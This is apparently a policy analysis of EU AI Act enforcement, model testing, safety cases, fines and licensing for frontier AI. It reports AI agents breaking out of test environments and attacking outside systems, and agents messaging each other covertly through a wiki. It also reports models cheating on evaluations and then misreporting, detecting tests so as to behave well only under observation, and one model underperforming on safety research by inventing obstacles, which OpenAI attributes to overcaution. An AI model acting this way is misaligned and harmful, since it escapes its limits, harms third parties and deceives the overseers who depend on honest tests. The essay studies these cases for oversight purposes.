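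Three independent researchers traced the agents to OpenAI and published their findings on 11 September, four months after the attack. OpenAI confirmed the agents were its own but said they had used the site to reach the internet for "benign tasks". A week later, a Commission spokesperson said the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but that the company had filed no formal report, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité conformément aux règles*.

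Whether OpenAI missed a deadline depends partly on when it found out about the attack. The software developer Willison (2026) writes in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems* that the company either could not find the attack in its own logs or knew about it and did not tell RubyGems. Even if OpenAI learned of its agents' role only on 11 September, the five-day deadline would have run out on 16 September. OpenAI could still argue that the attack was not a "serious" breach, since the law does not clearly define how severe an incident must be. It could also argue that the Act did not cover the models because they were still in testing.

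The same doubts apply to another incident, in which OpenAI agents wrote roughly 18,000 posts on a dormant German-language wiki and used it to pass messages to each other. The Code's deadlines cover security breaches and serious harm, and the incident was not obviously either, as The Next Web pointed out in *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. The Commission confirmed on 7 September that OpenAI had filed a report about the wiki, but Fortune (2026) notes that the Commission would not say when the report arrived. Euractiv nevertheless wrote on 18 September that OpenAI had not reported the incident.

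A reporting deadline that starts when a company learns of an incident gives it little reason to search thoroughly for incidents, and a thorough search takes a lot of work. Anthropic found the three break-ins it disclosed in July by searching about 141,000 transcripts of its models' test runs. It missed a set of transcripts and discovered a fourth break-in only in August, while collecting data for METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and had a Claude model review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). It found no other cases as serious.

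The Code requires signatories to keep track of incidents, but it does not specify how thoroughly they must search their own records. Lawmakers could require such searches at fixed intervals. They could also require a report whenever an agent enters an outside computer system without permission, even if it does no damage. That rule would have covered the RubyGems incident without any argument about severity.

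### Why test results can mislead

Test scores can be too high or too low. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested five leading models in 475 cybersecurity runs each, and all five cheated, according to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026). They looked up answers online, probed the test software or attacked systems unrelated to the task. When researchers asked afterward, the models admitted wrongdoing less than half the time. In one run, a setup error made the task impossible, and the model tried to break into AISI's own evaluation systems.

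Cheating on tests can make a model look more capable than it is. For a regulator trying to catch dangerous models, that is a less dangerous mistake than underestimating them. But cheating can also produce false reassurance. For example, if a developer tests whether a model can do safety work reliably, the model can pass by faking the result.

The more serious problem is that models increasingly recognise tests. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. An alignment evaluation checks whether a model behaves as its developer intends, often by giving it an opportunity to misbehave. A model that recognises the evaluation can pass by behaving well only during the test.

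A model that considers whether it is being tested does not necessarily behave differently as a result. But suppose a model always behaves well when it suspects a test, and it suspects one in 96 out of 100 tests. Only the other four provide evidence of how it behaves when it doesn't suspect a test. A model that misbehaved half the time in those conditions would still have about a 6% chance (0.5^4) of passing all four. If all 100 tests were informative, a model that misbehaved just 3% of the time would have about a 5% chance of passing them all.

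Anthropic has measured part of the effect by examining the internal workings of Mythos 5.2 during automated behaviour audits. In 43% of the transcripts, its researchers found signs that the model was treating the situation as a test and that this shaped a concrete choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company did not report how the choices changed. A model that suspects a test might become more or less careful, and a regulator can't correct the results without knowing which.

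Better tests may help. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk et al., 2026) tested whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants inside an AI company. It found no confirmed sabotage, and the models could not reliably tell the test sessions from real use, which is some of the best evidence that realistic testing is possible. But the models were older than Mythos 5.2, and *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) has since found that several properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

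A model may also perform below its ability without disclosing it. In August 2026, OpenAI staff noticed that GPT-6 Astra was abandoning working solutions and inventing obstacles when they asked it to help with safety research. The company then built pairs of coding tasks to test whether the subject matter was the cause. According to *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, the two versions of each task used technically identical code. They differed only in variable names, function names, comments and documentation, which made one version look like safety research and the other like research into making models more capable.

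Astra completed about 10% of the items on a hidden marking scheme in the safety versions and about 16% in the capability versions. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had essentially no gap. Astra's gap was still 5 percentage points after the researchers excluded open refusals, so refusals explain little of it. When they also excluded every run in which Astra expressed even a brief ethical doubt in its reasoning, the gap shrank to 0.75 points. OpenAI found no evidence that the model was trying to hide its abilities or hold back safety research as a strategy, and it considers excessive caution the simplest explanation.

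The test results are unreliable even if the harmless explanation is right. OpenAI's monitors did not flag most of these sessions as misalignment, but in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes an OpenAI researcher who says the behaviour can slow down safety research whatever the model's motive. If a model able to score 64 on the invented biology test from the previous section underperformed by the same proportion, it would score only 40. Stronger safeguards start at 60, so a developer that left a safety margin of nine points would still think the model was well below the threshold.

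Developers also use models to build and repair the tests. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* notes that Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex both helped with their own evaluation infrastructure, so a misaligned model could sabotage the software meant to catch it. Even a model that isn't hostile could weaken the tests by quietly doing poor work on safety tasks.

### Who should run the tests

Companies see problems in their models that outsiders miss. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that when some of the company's staff were given access to a model trained for long-running tasks, they saw new kinds of failure that pre-release tests had not caught, and the company paused access. Company tests can also stop a release. In autumn 2026, OpenAI cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model gave less reliable accounts of its own work and was worse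 at staying within limits set by users, according to Digital Trends (*OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*). But OpenAI chose the standard that the model failed to meet, and it could have chosen a lower one.

Outside contractors have less reason to test a model leniently, but they can make mistakes too. All four Anthropic break-ins happened in cybersecurity tests built by a single outside partner. Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. A regulator that relies on contractors should inspect their security as well as their results.

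State testers have no commercial interest in the result and may have access to classified knowledge useful for testing weapons risks. But they too can lose control of a test. In August 2026, AISI reported that agents in one of its cyber tests had used their internet access to act against real people. It paused its highest-risk cyber tests, tightened control of internet access and began monitoring the tests as they ran. By October it could resume most of them, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

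The three kinds of tester make different mistakes, so a regulator would do best to use all of them and look more closely where their results disagree. The AI Office has the power to run its own evaluations, and it has started to check on the other testers. Soares reports that the Office's first formal information requests covered how providers allow independent outside testing.

People inside a company can reveal what no outside test would show, such as a result that managers chose to leave out of a report. The AI Office has set up an anonymous channel for engineers, contractors and others with a professional connection to a provider. Whistleblowers can write in any EU language and answer follow-up questions without giving their names, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). Companies that build products on another company's model have a separate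 channel, but they must identify themselves.

The Code gives whistleblowers only weak support, listing non-retaliation as one example of a healthy risk culture, alongside staff surveys and clear communication from management. The EU's separate whistleblower directive gives stronger protection, but an engineer in San Francisco may not be able to rely on it.

### Safety cases

A regulator can collect results and look for signs of danger, or it can require the developer to argue, with evidence, that the model is safe enough for a particular use. This argument is called a safety case, and other dangerous industries, such as nuclear power, have long used them.

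A developer might argue, for example, that a model will not steal its own weights while staff use it. The developer could support this with evidence that the model lacks the necessary skills (from capability tests), that monitors would catch an attempt (from exercises in which testers plant simulated thefts), or that the model does not try (from behaviour audits). Of these, behaviour audits are the most vulnerable to models that recognise tests.

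Combining arguments helps only if they fail for different reasons. If monitoring and good behaviour each failed in 10% of cases, independently, both would fail in 1%. But a model that understood how its developer was watching it might pass the audits and evade the monitors. In the worst case, both would then fail in 10% of cases.

Anthropic published an early exercise of this kind in October 2025. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the risk of misaligned actions by the company's models contributing substantially to a later catastrophe was "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic released the report with one internal review and one by METR. METR also reviewed a later report on Claude Opus 4.6, with access to an unredacted version (METR, 2026). In early 2026, METR assessed the risk from agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta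 and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states whether redactions removed anything important to its conclusions.

In October 2026, METR published a review of a newer report in which Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause such harm, and much less because of safeguards and alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Anthropic concedes much of this. Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that the company thinks its models may recognise tests and understand its monitoring better than its researchers believe.

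A developer that argues its model is safe because it lacks dangerous capabilities must make that argument again for each more capable model, and the argument will eventually fail. The developer would then have to rely on safeguards and alignment, for which METR found the evidence weakest. A regulator that accepted the conclusion in October without examining the reasons for it might have approved the next model on the same basis.

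METR also based part of its judgment on examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version. These examples led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A regulator or its reviewers therefore need the full text of a safety case, not just the published version.

A Model Report is already close to a safety case, because it must justify the decision to proceed and state when that justification would no longer hold. The main difference is that the company decides whether its own argument is good enough, and it may not look hard for evidence against its conclusion. An independent reviewer would have to test the argument by looking for the strongest case that the model is dangerous, and the developer would have to answer that case before proceeding.

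### When tests are inconclusive

Most real results do not settle whether a model is dangerous. To test Mythos 5.2, Anthropic asked teams of experts to plan difficult biological work with the model's help. Graders estimated that the teams would have needed 15 working days to reproduce their submissions without the model, compared with 8.4 days for Opus 5.5. But no submission has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic decided that the model had not crossed its higher biology threshold. Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees with the decision but wants to know what score would have changed it.

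The law has to specify whether the developer or the regulator prevails when test results are inconclusive. Suppose that one in ten new frontier models is dangerous, and that tests wrongly flag 10% of safe models. A weak test, which models can recognise or underperform on, catches half of the dangerous ones, while a strong test catches 95%. The probability that a model is dangerous after passing the weak test is then (0.1 × 0.5) ÷ (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.9), or about 6%.

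The last two columns compare two possible laws. Under the first, the regulator can stop a release only by showing that the model is more likely than not to be dangerous. Under the second, the developer can release the model only by showing that the chance of danger is below 1%.

| Test and result | Chance that the model is dangerous | Regulator must prove danger | Developer must prove safety |
|---|---|---|---|
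| Weak test, pass | 6% | Release | Hold |
| Weak test, fail | 36% | Release | Hold |
| Strong test, pass | 0.6% | Release | Release |
| Strong test, fail | 51% | Hold | Hold |

With the weak test, whether a model can be released depends only on who has the burden of proof. A regulator that had to prove danger could not stop even a model that had failed, and a developer that had to prove safety could not release even one that had passed. With the strong test, the decision is the same under both laws.

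The burden of proof also affects how much a developer will spend on testing. A developer that must prove its model safe has reason to pay for a good test, because it can't release the model without one. If the regulator must instead prove the model dangerous, the developer gains from weak tests, because they don't produce enough evidence to stop a release.

However, until such tests exist, putting the burden on the developer works almost like a ban. In the example, nine out of ten models are safe, and the weak test would hold back all of them. The biology safeguards that several developers added in 2025 show that this caution can have real drawbacks. Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a real laboratory with or without help from mid-2025 AI models. The models made no significant difference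 to whether participants completed a core set of tasks.

A law that held those models back until their developers proved them safe would have delayed products that probably gave novices little practical help. But a trial of 153 people can miss a modest effect, and this one tested models from mid-2025. By the time the results appeared in February 2026, the developers had moved on to newer models. Trials on this scale are useful for checking whether the laboratory and written tests reflect real danger, but they are usually too slow to inform the decision to release a particular model.

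The Code's preamble refers to the precautionary principle, under which authorities may act against a serious risk before the science is complete. This principle and the Code's rule on when a signatory may proceed formally put the burden of proof on the developer. In practice, the burden moves back to the regulator, because the developer judges its own evidence and the Commission, if it disagrees, has to show that the judgment was wrong.

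A law could also require more evidence for steps that are harder to reverse. A developer might need modest evidence to test a model in a sealed environment, more to give it to thousands of staff, and the most to publish the weights, because publication cannot be undone if the tests turn out to be wrong.

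## Enforcing the rules

Under the AI Act, a developer that judges its own model safe enough can proceed without approval, so the Act's limits depend on what the European Commission does when it disagrees. The table below lists the powers the Commission exercises through the AI Office. The Digital Omnibus, which William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) identifies as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, amended other parts of the Act in July 2026, but the Commission's consolidated text shows no change to the articles that contain these powers.

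| Article | What the Commission can do | When |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Request documents and information | To check compliance, or to support the Scientific Panel's work |
| 92 | Evaluate the model | When the information is insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk |
| 93(1)(a) | Request steps to comply with Articles 53 and 54 | When necessary and appropriate |
| 93(1)(b) | Request measures that reduce a risk | When an evaluation has also raised a serious and substantiated concern |
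| 93(1)(c) | Request that the provider restrict, withdraw or recall the model | When necessary and appropriate |
| 101 | Impose a fine | When the provider intentionally or negligently broke a rule or refused a request |

### From questions to evaluation

According to Wilson Sonsini, a law firm, the AI Office prefers to begin with "technical compliance dialogues", in which it discusses a provider's practices without using its formal powers. If that doesn't resolve its concerns, it can send a formal request. *Article 91* lets the European Commission demand the documents that providers must keep under Articles 53 and 55, along with anything else it needs to check compliance. Each request must state its purpose, a deadline and the possible fines. A provider's lawyers may answer for it, but the provider remains responsible for any errors.

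Under the European Commission's *Article 92* text, the AI Office can then evaluate the model itself, after consulting a board of member-state representatives. It can skip the paperwork stage when investigating a systemic risk, for instance after an alert from the Scientific Panel. It can also appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (European Commission, 2026), which took effect on 10 August, sets out the details. Evaluators can ask for the source code, the weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the ability to change the system's state while they interact with it. They can have as much access as the provider's own employees. The Commission can also make the provider switch off any logging that would record what the evaluators do. This is useful because a developer that could read the regulator's test questions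 could train its next model on them.

When the Commission chooses an expert, it must consider any contracts the expert has had with a provider over at least the previous 12 months. The rule protects independence, but many people who can test frontier models learned how by working for the developers. Joel Christoph, a Harvard researcher, notes in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (2026) that few independent evaluators are qualified to do this work.

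### The gap in Article 93

*Article 93* lets the European Commission ask a provider, after an investigation, to take "appropriate measures to comply" with Articles 53 and 54. Article 53 covers documentation, copyright and the summary of training content, and Article 54 requires providers from outside the EU to appoint a representative there. The sentence granting this power does not mention Article 55, which contains the systemic-risk duties, including the duty to protect a model against theft.

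Suppose a provider protects its weights so badly that a competent thief could copy them. The Commission can ask about the security under Article 91, but it can't simply request that the provider comply with Article 55. Before it can request better protection to reduce risk, it must evaluate the model and find a serious and substantiated concern of systemic risk at EU level. Questioning the model would reveal almost nothing about who could steal it, so the evaluators would have to use their access to the hosting infrastructure.

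The Commission can ask a provider to take its model off the market without an evaluation. Read literally, the rules therefore require less preparation for the most drastic measure than for a milder one. A court would probably expect the Commission to try the milder one first, since EU law requires measures to be proportionate.

Article 55 is still binding despite the omission, and the Commission can fine a provider for breaking it, as it can for any relevant provision of the Act. If a company fails to report an incident, for example, the Commission can obtain the facts under Article 91 and then fine the company for the missing report. But the Commission lacks a simple way to order a provider to fix a breach before punishing it. Lawmakers could fix this by adding "and 55" to the sentence, and they missed a chance to do so in the Digital Omnibus.

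### Commitments and urgent measures

The AI Office can open a "structured dialogue", a formal discussion with the provider, before it requests information, access or measures. If a provider of a systemic-risk model offers commitments during talks about measures, the Commission can make those commitments binding and close the matter. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, where companies often settle a case by promising to change their behaviour.

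Binding commitments are attractive to a small regulator because it doesn't have to prove that anyone broke the law. They are also quick, which matters when a provider may replace its model within months. But the provider proposes the terms, so they can have the same weakness as the frameworks that companies write for themselves. Article 101 doesn't list breaching a binding commitment among the grounds for a fine, but under the implementing regulation the Commission can reopen a closed fining case if a provider breaks its commitments.

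The implementing regulation lets the Commission order interim measures, such as preventing a model from reaching the market, before it opens proceedings for a fine. To do so, the Commission must make an initial ("prima facie") finding that the provider has infringed the Act, and there must be an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects.

This is the closest the EU has to a power to stop a release, and it may not survive a legal challenge. The Act authorises the Commission to adopt "detailed arrangements" for evaluations and "procedural safeguards" for fines, and a provider could argue that an order keeping its product off the market goes well beyond both. The Commission could answer that Article 93 already allows it to restrict a model. But that article only covers requests, and the provider has a right to be heard before most of them.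 Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* text gives model providers the rights in the EU's market surveillance regulation, which allows at least ten working days for a response, except in urgent cases.

### One ceiling for fines

Published accounts differ on the maximum fine for refusing to give the Commission information. Christoph puts it at 1% of turnover or €7.5 million. A Reuters report published by ARY News gives a range from €7.5 million or 1.5% to €35 million or 7%, depending on the violation.

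The European Commission's *Article 101* text caps fines for providers of general-purpose models at 3% of worldwide annual turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same cap applies to breaking the rules, refusing or falsifying information, ignoring a request under Article 93 and denying access for an evaluation. The 1% cap in Article 99(5), as Mondaq explains, applies to providers of AI systems that mislead national authorities or the bodies that assess their products. The 7% cap applies to violations of the Act's bans, including the new one on sexual images.

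When every violation has the same maximum fine, a company that expects to be fined for what its records contain loses little by withholding them, unless the Commission adds the two fines together. Article 101 doesn't specify whether fines for several violations share the 3% limit. It also mentions "periodic penalty payments", usually a charge for each day of non-compliance, but expressly empowers the Commission only to impose fines. Without daily penalties, a provider could ignore a request to withdraw a model, pay one fine and keep selling the model while the Commission prepared another case.

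Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages. It has five years from the conduct to impose the fine. Each formal step, such as an information request, restarts that period, but the total normally cannot exceed ten years. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

### Does the fine deter?

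A fine of three per cent of annual turnover equals about eleven days of sales (0.03 × 365). If the company's turnover has tripled since the year used for the calculation, the fine equals 3.65 days of current sales.

Suppose a company had turnover of €10 billion last year and has €30 billion this year. The largest possible fine is €300 million. The company is considering releasing a model a month early, without the testing that Article 55 requires. It expects the early release to raise that month's sales of about €2.5 billion by 10%, and half of the extra revenue to be profit, so it would gain about €125 million. If it puts its chance of receiving the maximum fine at 25%, the expected fine is €75 million, so it would expect to profit from releasing early.

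The table gives the smallest increase in one month's sales that would make early release profitable, again assuming that half of the extra revenue is profit.

| Chance of the maximum fine | Turnover unchanged since last year | Turnover tripled since last year |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7% | 2% |
| 25% | 18% | 6% |
| 50% | 37% | 12% |
| 100% | 73% | 24% |

Even if a fine were certain, it might not stop a fast-growing company from releasing a model that it expected to be very popular. The table also overstates the likely fines, because the Commission must scale each fine to the gravity and duration of the offence and would rarely impose the maximum.

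A slow investigation could make the fine a stronger deterrent to a fast-growing company. In EU competition law, the "preceding" year is the year before the decision, not the year before the offence. If the same rule applies here, and the company's turnover triples again to €90 billion next year, a fine imposed the year after could reach €2.7 billion. That is about 33 days of sales at the rate when it released the model, and a 25% chance of paying it would outweigh the gain in the example several times over. But few companies can count on tripling their turnover twice. An early release may also win customers who stay for years, so the gain would grow with the company too.

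The ceiling affects companies unevenly. The Commission calculates it on worldwide turnover, and Christoph estimates that for Alphabet, Google's parent company, it would exceed €9 billion. Alphabet earns most of its money from advertising, so a month's lead for one model would have to be enormously valuable to justify that risk. A company that sells little except AI models has far less to lose.

### Losing the European market

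A company would usually lose more from having to withdraw its models from the market than from a fine. Suppose a company makes a fifth of its sales in the EU and has to withdraw all its models there. Its lost sales would exceed the maximum fine after 55 days if its turnover had stayed the same, or after 18 days if its turnover had tripled. Over a full year, it would lose the equivalent of 73 days of its total sales.

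The Commission is more likely to act against a single model, and the provider could then move its European customers to an older one. If it kept two-thirds of the revenue, its losses would take three times as long to equal the fine. But customers who switch to a rival during a withdrawal may never return, and a fine doesn't have that effect.

Removing a model also hurts the people who depend on it, which makes the Commission less likely to order a removal. In Germany, Patrick Cornelißen has advised project managers to list the availability of AI models in the EU as a separate risk and to rehearse switching to another supplier (Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). He considers a recall unlikely but no longer unthinkable.

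Taking a product off sale in Europe wouldn't have stopped the tests that led to the break-ins of summer 2026. The company could have kept testing and training the model, and selling it everywhere else. The threat of removal is more useful for getting a provider to settle, since one that wants to keep its European customers may accept stricter safety commitments than the Commission could easily impose directly.

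### The record since August 2026

Before August 2026, the Commission had to rely on companies to offer access to their models. In May, OpenAI volunteered access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, but four or five meetings with Anthropic had produced no agreement on access to its Mythos model, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. By 10 September, the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing both Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to Cornelißen. It's hard to tell whether the Commission's new powers helped persuade Anthropic.

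The AI Office sent its first formal information requests within weeks of gaining its powers. Mondaq dates them to 29 August, but the lawyer Andreas Mätzler gives 24 August (Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The earlier date is more likely, because 29 August was a Saturday and Mätzler's firm represents model providers.

The requests fell into two groups. One went to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summaries of their training content and had not joined the informal dialogues. The other, on safety, went to developers of some of the most advanced models and asked about security, outside evaluation and how they monitored models after release. The figure of "more than 30 providers" therefore mostly reflects overdue summaries, and only the safety requests relate to dangerous capabilities.

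Mätzler reports that the letters were titled "Simple request for information". For AI systems, according to Mondaq, a company doesn't have to answer a "simple" request and risks a fine only if it gives false information in its answer. For models, Article 91 doesn't distinguish simple requests from others, and Article 101 allows a fine for failing to comply with any request made under Article 91. A provider that ignored a letter because of its title would therefore run a considerable risk of being fined.

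On 11 September, the day researchers published their findings about the RubyGems attack, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier was asked what the Act could do about such incidents. He replied that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen points out that the Commission had not previously raised a recall in public in connection with specific incidents.

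The AI Office's next steps were more cautious. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily handed over documents about their incidents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. On 6 November it put further questions to both companies. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, told journalists in Lisbon that the Commission had received incident reports but lacked an overall picture. She said that it had learned of some cases from the press, and that the companies didn't always know what their agents were doing.

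The Commission asked how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor, according to Uuk. The Commission received both companies' replies on 24 November (KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*).

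The Commission plans to open formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic in December or January, according to people cited in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. Officially, it has "only sent requests for information" and is assessing the answers. It has not announced an evaluation under Article 92, a request under Article 93 or a fine. The companies would probably dispute that the Act covers models still being tested, but Bloomberg's sources think the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

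Other developers have had incidents too. In October, Virkkunen also mentioned Google DeepMind, Meta and independent evaluators, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed some of their incidents, and companies may disclose less in future if the first formal cases target only those that did so. Under Article 101, the Commission must take a provider's commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine. It could reduce the risk of companies disclosing less by giving clear credit for prompt reports.

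### Staff and speed

The AI Office had 145 staff in July 2026, of whom 34 worked on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Virkkunen told the European Parliament that most of the safety unit's staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity (Agence Europe, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*).

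Christoph reports that Pour Demain, a think tank, recommended at least 160 people by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models alone. The two teams closest to that work have 72 people between them, or 45% of that target. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. Even if all of them went to these teams, they would still be 50 people short of the recommended minimum.

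The AI Office's workload is growing as well. It also oversees AI systems whose provider made the underlying model, AI built into the largest online platforms, and part of the new ban on sexual images. Chloé Touzet, of the research organisation SaferAI, estimated that only about 35 people work on enforcement, and told Soares that these staff should concentrate on the few providers with the most capable models.

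Staff numbers affect whether the office can check what companies tell it. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts of its models' work for further break-ins, and a regulator can't repeat a search of that size with a few dozen people. According to Uuk, three civil-society groups, including Pour Demain, called in an open letter to EU leaders for the capacity to verify companies' claims about compute and test results. The office could start by checking random samples with its own automated tools, which would take far fewer people than repeating the full search.

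The Digital Services Act, which the Commission also enforces itself, is the best guide to the likely pace of enforcement. Its duties for the largest platforms began in August 2023, and the Commission opened its first formal case, against X, that December. It issued the first fine, €120 million against X, in December 2025, almost two years later.

If the Commission opens a case against OpenAI by January 2027, it will have taken about as long to start as it did under the Digital Services Act. At the same pace, a fine would follow around the end of 2028, more than two years after the Hugging Face break-in. The models involved would probably have been replaced by then. An AI Act case could take longer, because the Commission's platform team had more staff and long experience of competition cases.

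Formal cases can have an effect before they end. Christoph thinks platforms took the Digital Services Act more seriously once the Commission began requesting information and publishing preliminary findings. The AI Office could have a similar influence on developers, especially if it uses the threat of removal to obtain binding commitments early. Those commitments would have to be specific enough for the Office to check.

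Politics may slow enforcement. When the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under the Digital Markets Act, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price", according to Soares. Whenever the Commission hesitates for fear of retaliation, developers have reason to think a fine is less likely, which weakens the deterrent effect of the 3% ceiling.

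### Liability after the harm

Fines go to public budgets, so victims need a separate way to recover their losses. The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, while the 1985 directive continues to cover older ones. The new directive expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. A manufacturer must pay for harm caused by a defect even if it wasn't careless, and the directive doesn't cap the total.

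Hugging Face could not have claimed compensation under the directive, even if it had applied in July. Only individuals can claim, for death, injury, or damage to property or data that they don't use solely for professional purposes. A hacked company has to rely on contracts or on national negligence law, which normally requires it to prove fault. The Commission proposed a separate law to make such claims easier for victims of AI, but withdrew it in 2025.

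An individual whose family photographs were destroyed by an escaped agent could bring a claim, but the developer might have a defence, because a manufacturer is not liable if it proves that it never placed the product on the market or put it into service. In *Veedfald* (2001), a case under the old directive, a Danish hospital had used a defective fluid, made by another hospital with the same owner, to prepare a kidney for transplant. The EU's Court of Justice ruled that the owner could not rely on a similar defence, although the fluid had never been sold, and explained that the defence was meant mainly for products that someone else had removed from the manufacturing process.

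An escaped AI agent doesn't fit neatly into either situation, because nobody stole it and nobody chose to use it on the victim. A model that escapes from a sealed test resembles an unfinished product that leaves the factory against its maker's wishes. One that staff were already using for their daily work is closer to the hospital's fluid. If courts accept the defence whenever a developer shows that it didn't intend the escape, developers will have less reason to pay for strong containment.

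A second defence protects a manufacturer if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. This could favour AI developers, since researchers still can't reliably detect misalignment. Developers would benefit from gaps in their own field's knowledge, although they are better placed than anyone else to fill them.

Other parts of the directive help the victim. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. If technical complexity makes it too difficult to prove a defect or its link to the harm, the court can presume whichever is in question once the victim has shown that it is likely. The court must also consider any recall or other safety intervention by a regulator when it decides whether the product was defective. If the Commission recalled a model, people in all 27 member states could cite the recall in their claims for damages.

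## Requiring government approval before release

The European Commission can act against a general-purpose model mostly after its release, and a case may take longer than the model stays on sale. Prior approval, also called licensing, would have the government decide before release. Neither the EU nor the United States requires such approval by statute for general-purpose models. In the summer of 2026, however, the US government decided when two leading developers could sell their newest models, and by December members of Congress had proposed several bills that would write such decisions into law.

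### The steps of an approval

Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced a bill of this kind, the American AI Security Act, in November 2026. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, developers would have to give the US National Security Agency (NSA) access to each covered model before release, along with information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would have 30 days, with a possible extension of 30 more, to check whether the model could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The developer could then generally release the model only after following the NSA's recommendations.

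Lawmakers could design each of these steps differently, starting with who has to apply. Gottheimer and Lawler would have the government review models, but a law could also license companies. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) makes the general case for rules that cover large developers instead of particular models. Representative Pramila Jayapal has proposed federal charters for AI companies, which would need reapproval every ten years (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies*, 2026). A charter lets the government check a company's security and management, but it reveals little about models the company will train years later. Jayapal would therefore also require federal approval for each high-risk system.

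Government officials or government-licensed private bodies can do the testing. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that there are only about five frontier labs, so government testing could be faster and more independent than a private industry built from scratch. The Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion article, defends private verifiers, arguing that nobody yet knows when a model has had enough testing and that a market for verification would attract the money and talent to work that out. A government could do both by running the reviews itself and paying private groups to develop better methods.

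The law also has to settle what happens if the agency doesn't answer in time. Gottheimer and Lawler's bill would let the developer go ahead if the government missed its deadline, so an understaffed agency would stop very little. If silence meant refusal, the same staff shortage would in effect ban new models without any legislature having voted for it. Officials would also have a reason to delay, because the public will blame them for a disaster they approved but hardly notice a safe model that arrives late. One compromise would be to treat silence as permission to release a model that stays on the developer's own servers, but not to publish its weights. The review period should start only when the agency has a complete file and working access to the model, or a developer could use up the time by sending documents late.

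Approval can come with conditions, such as limiting a model to vetted organisations for the first two months. The authority also needs the power to withdraw approval when new evidence appears, for example if somebody finds a way around the safeguards.

A developer that is refused approval needs a way to appeal. An ordinary lawsuit can outlast the commercial life of a model, so the law would have to give the court a deadline too, and specify whether the model stays off the market during the appeal. The result would also depend on how far judges defer to the agency. Judges who accept any reasonable reading of the test results will usually uphold a refusal, while judges who weigh the evidence afresh may overturn many, because test results are often inconclusive.

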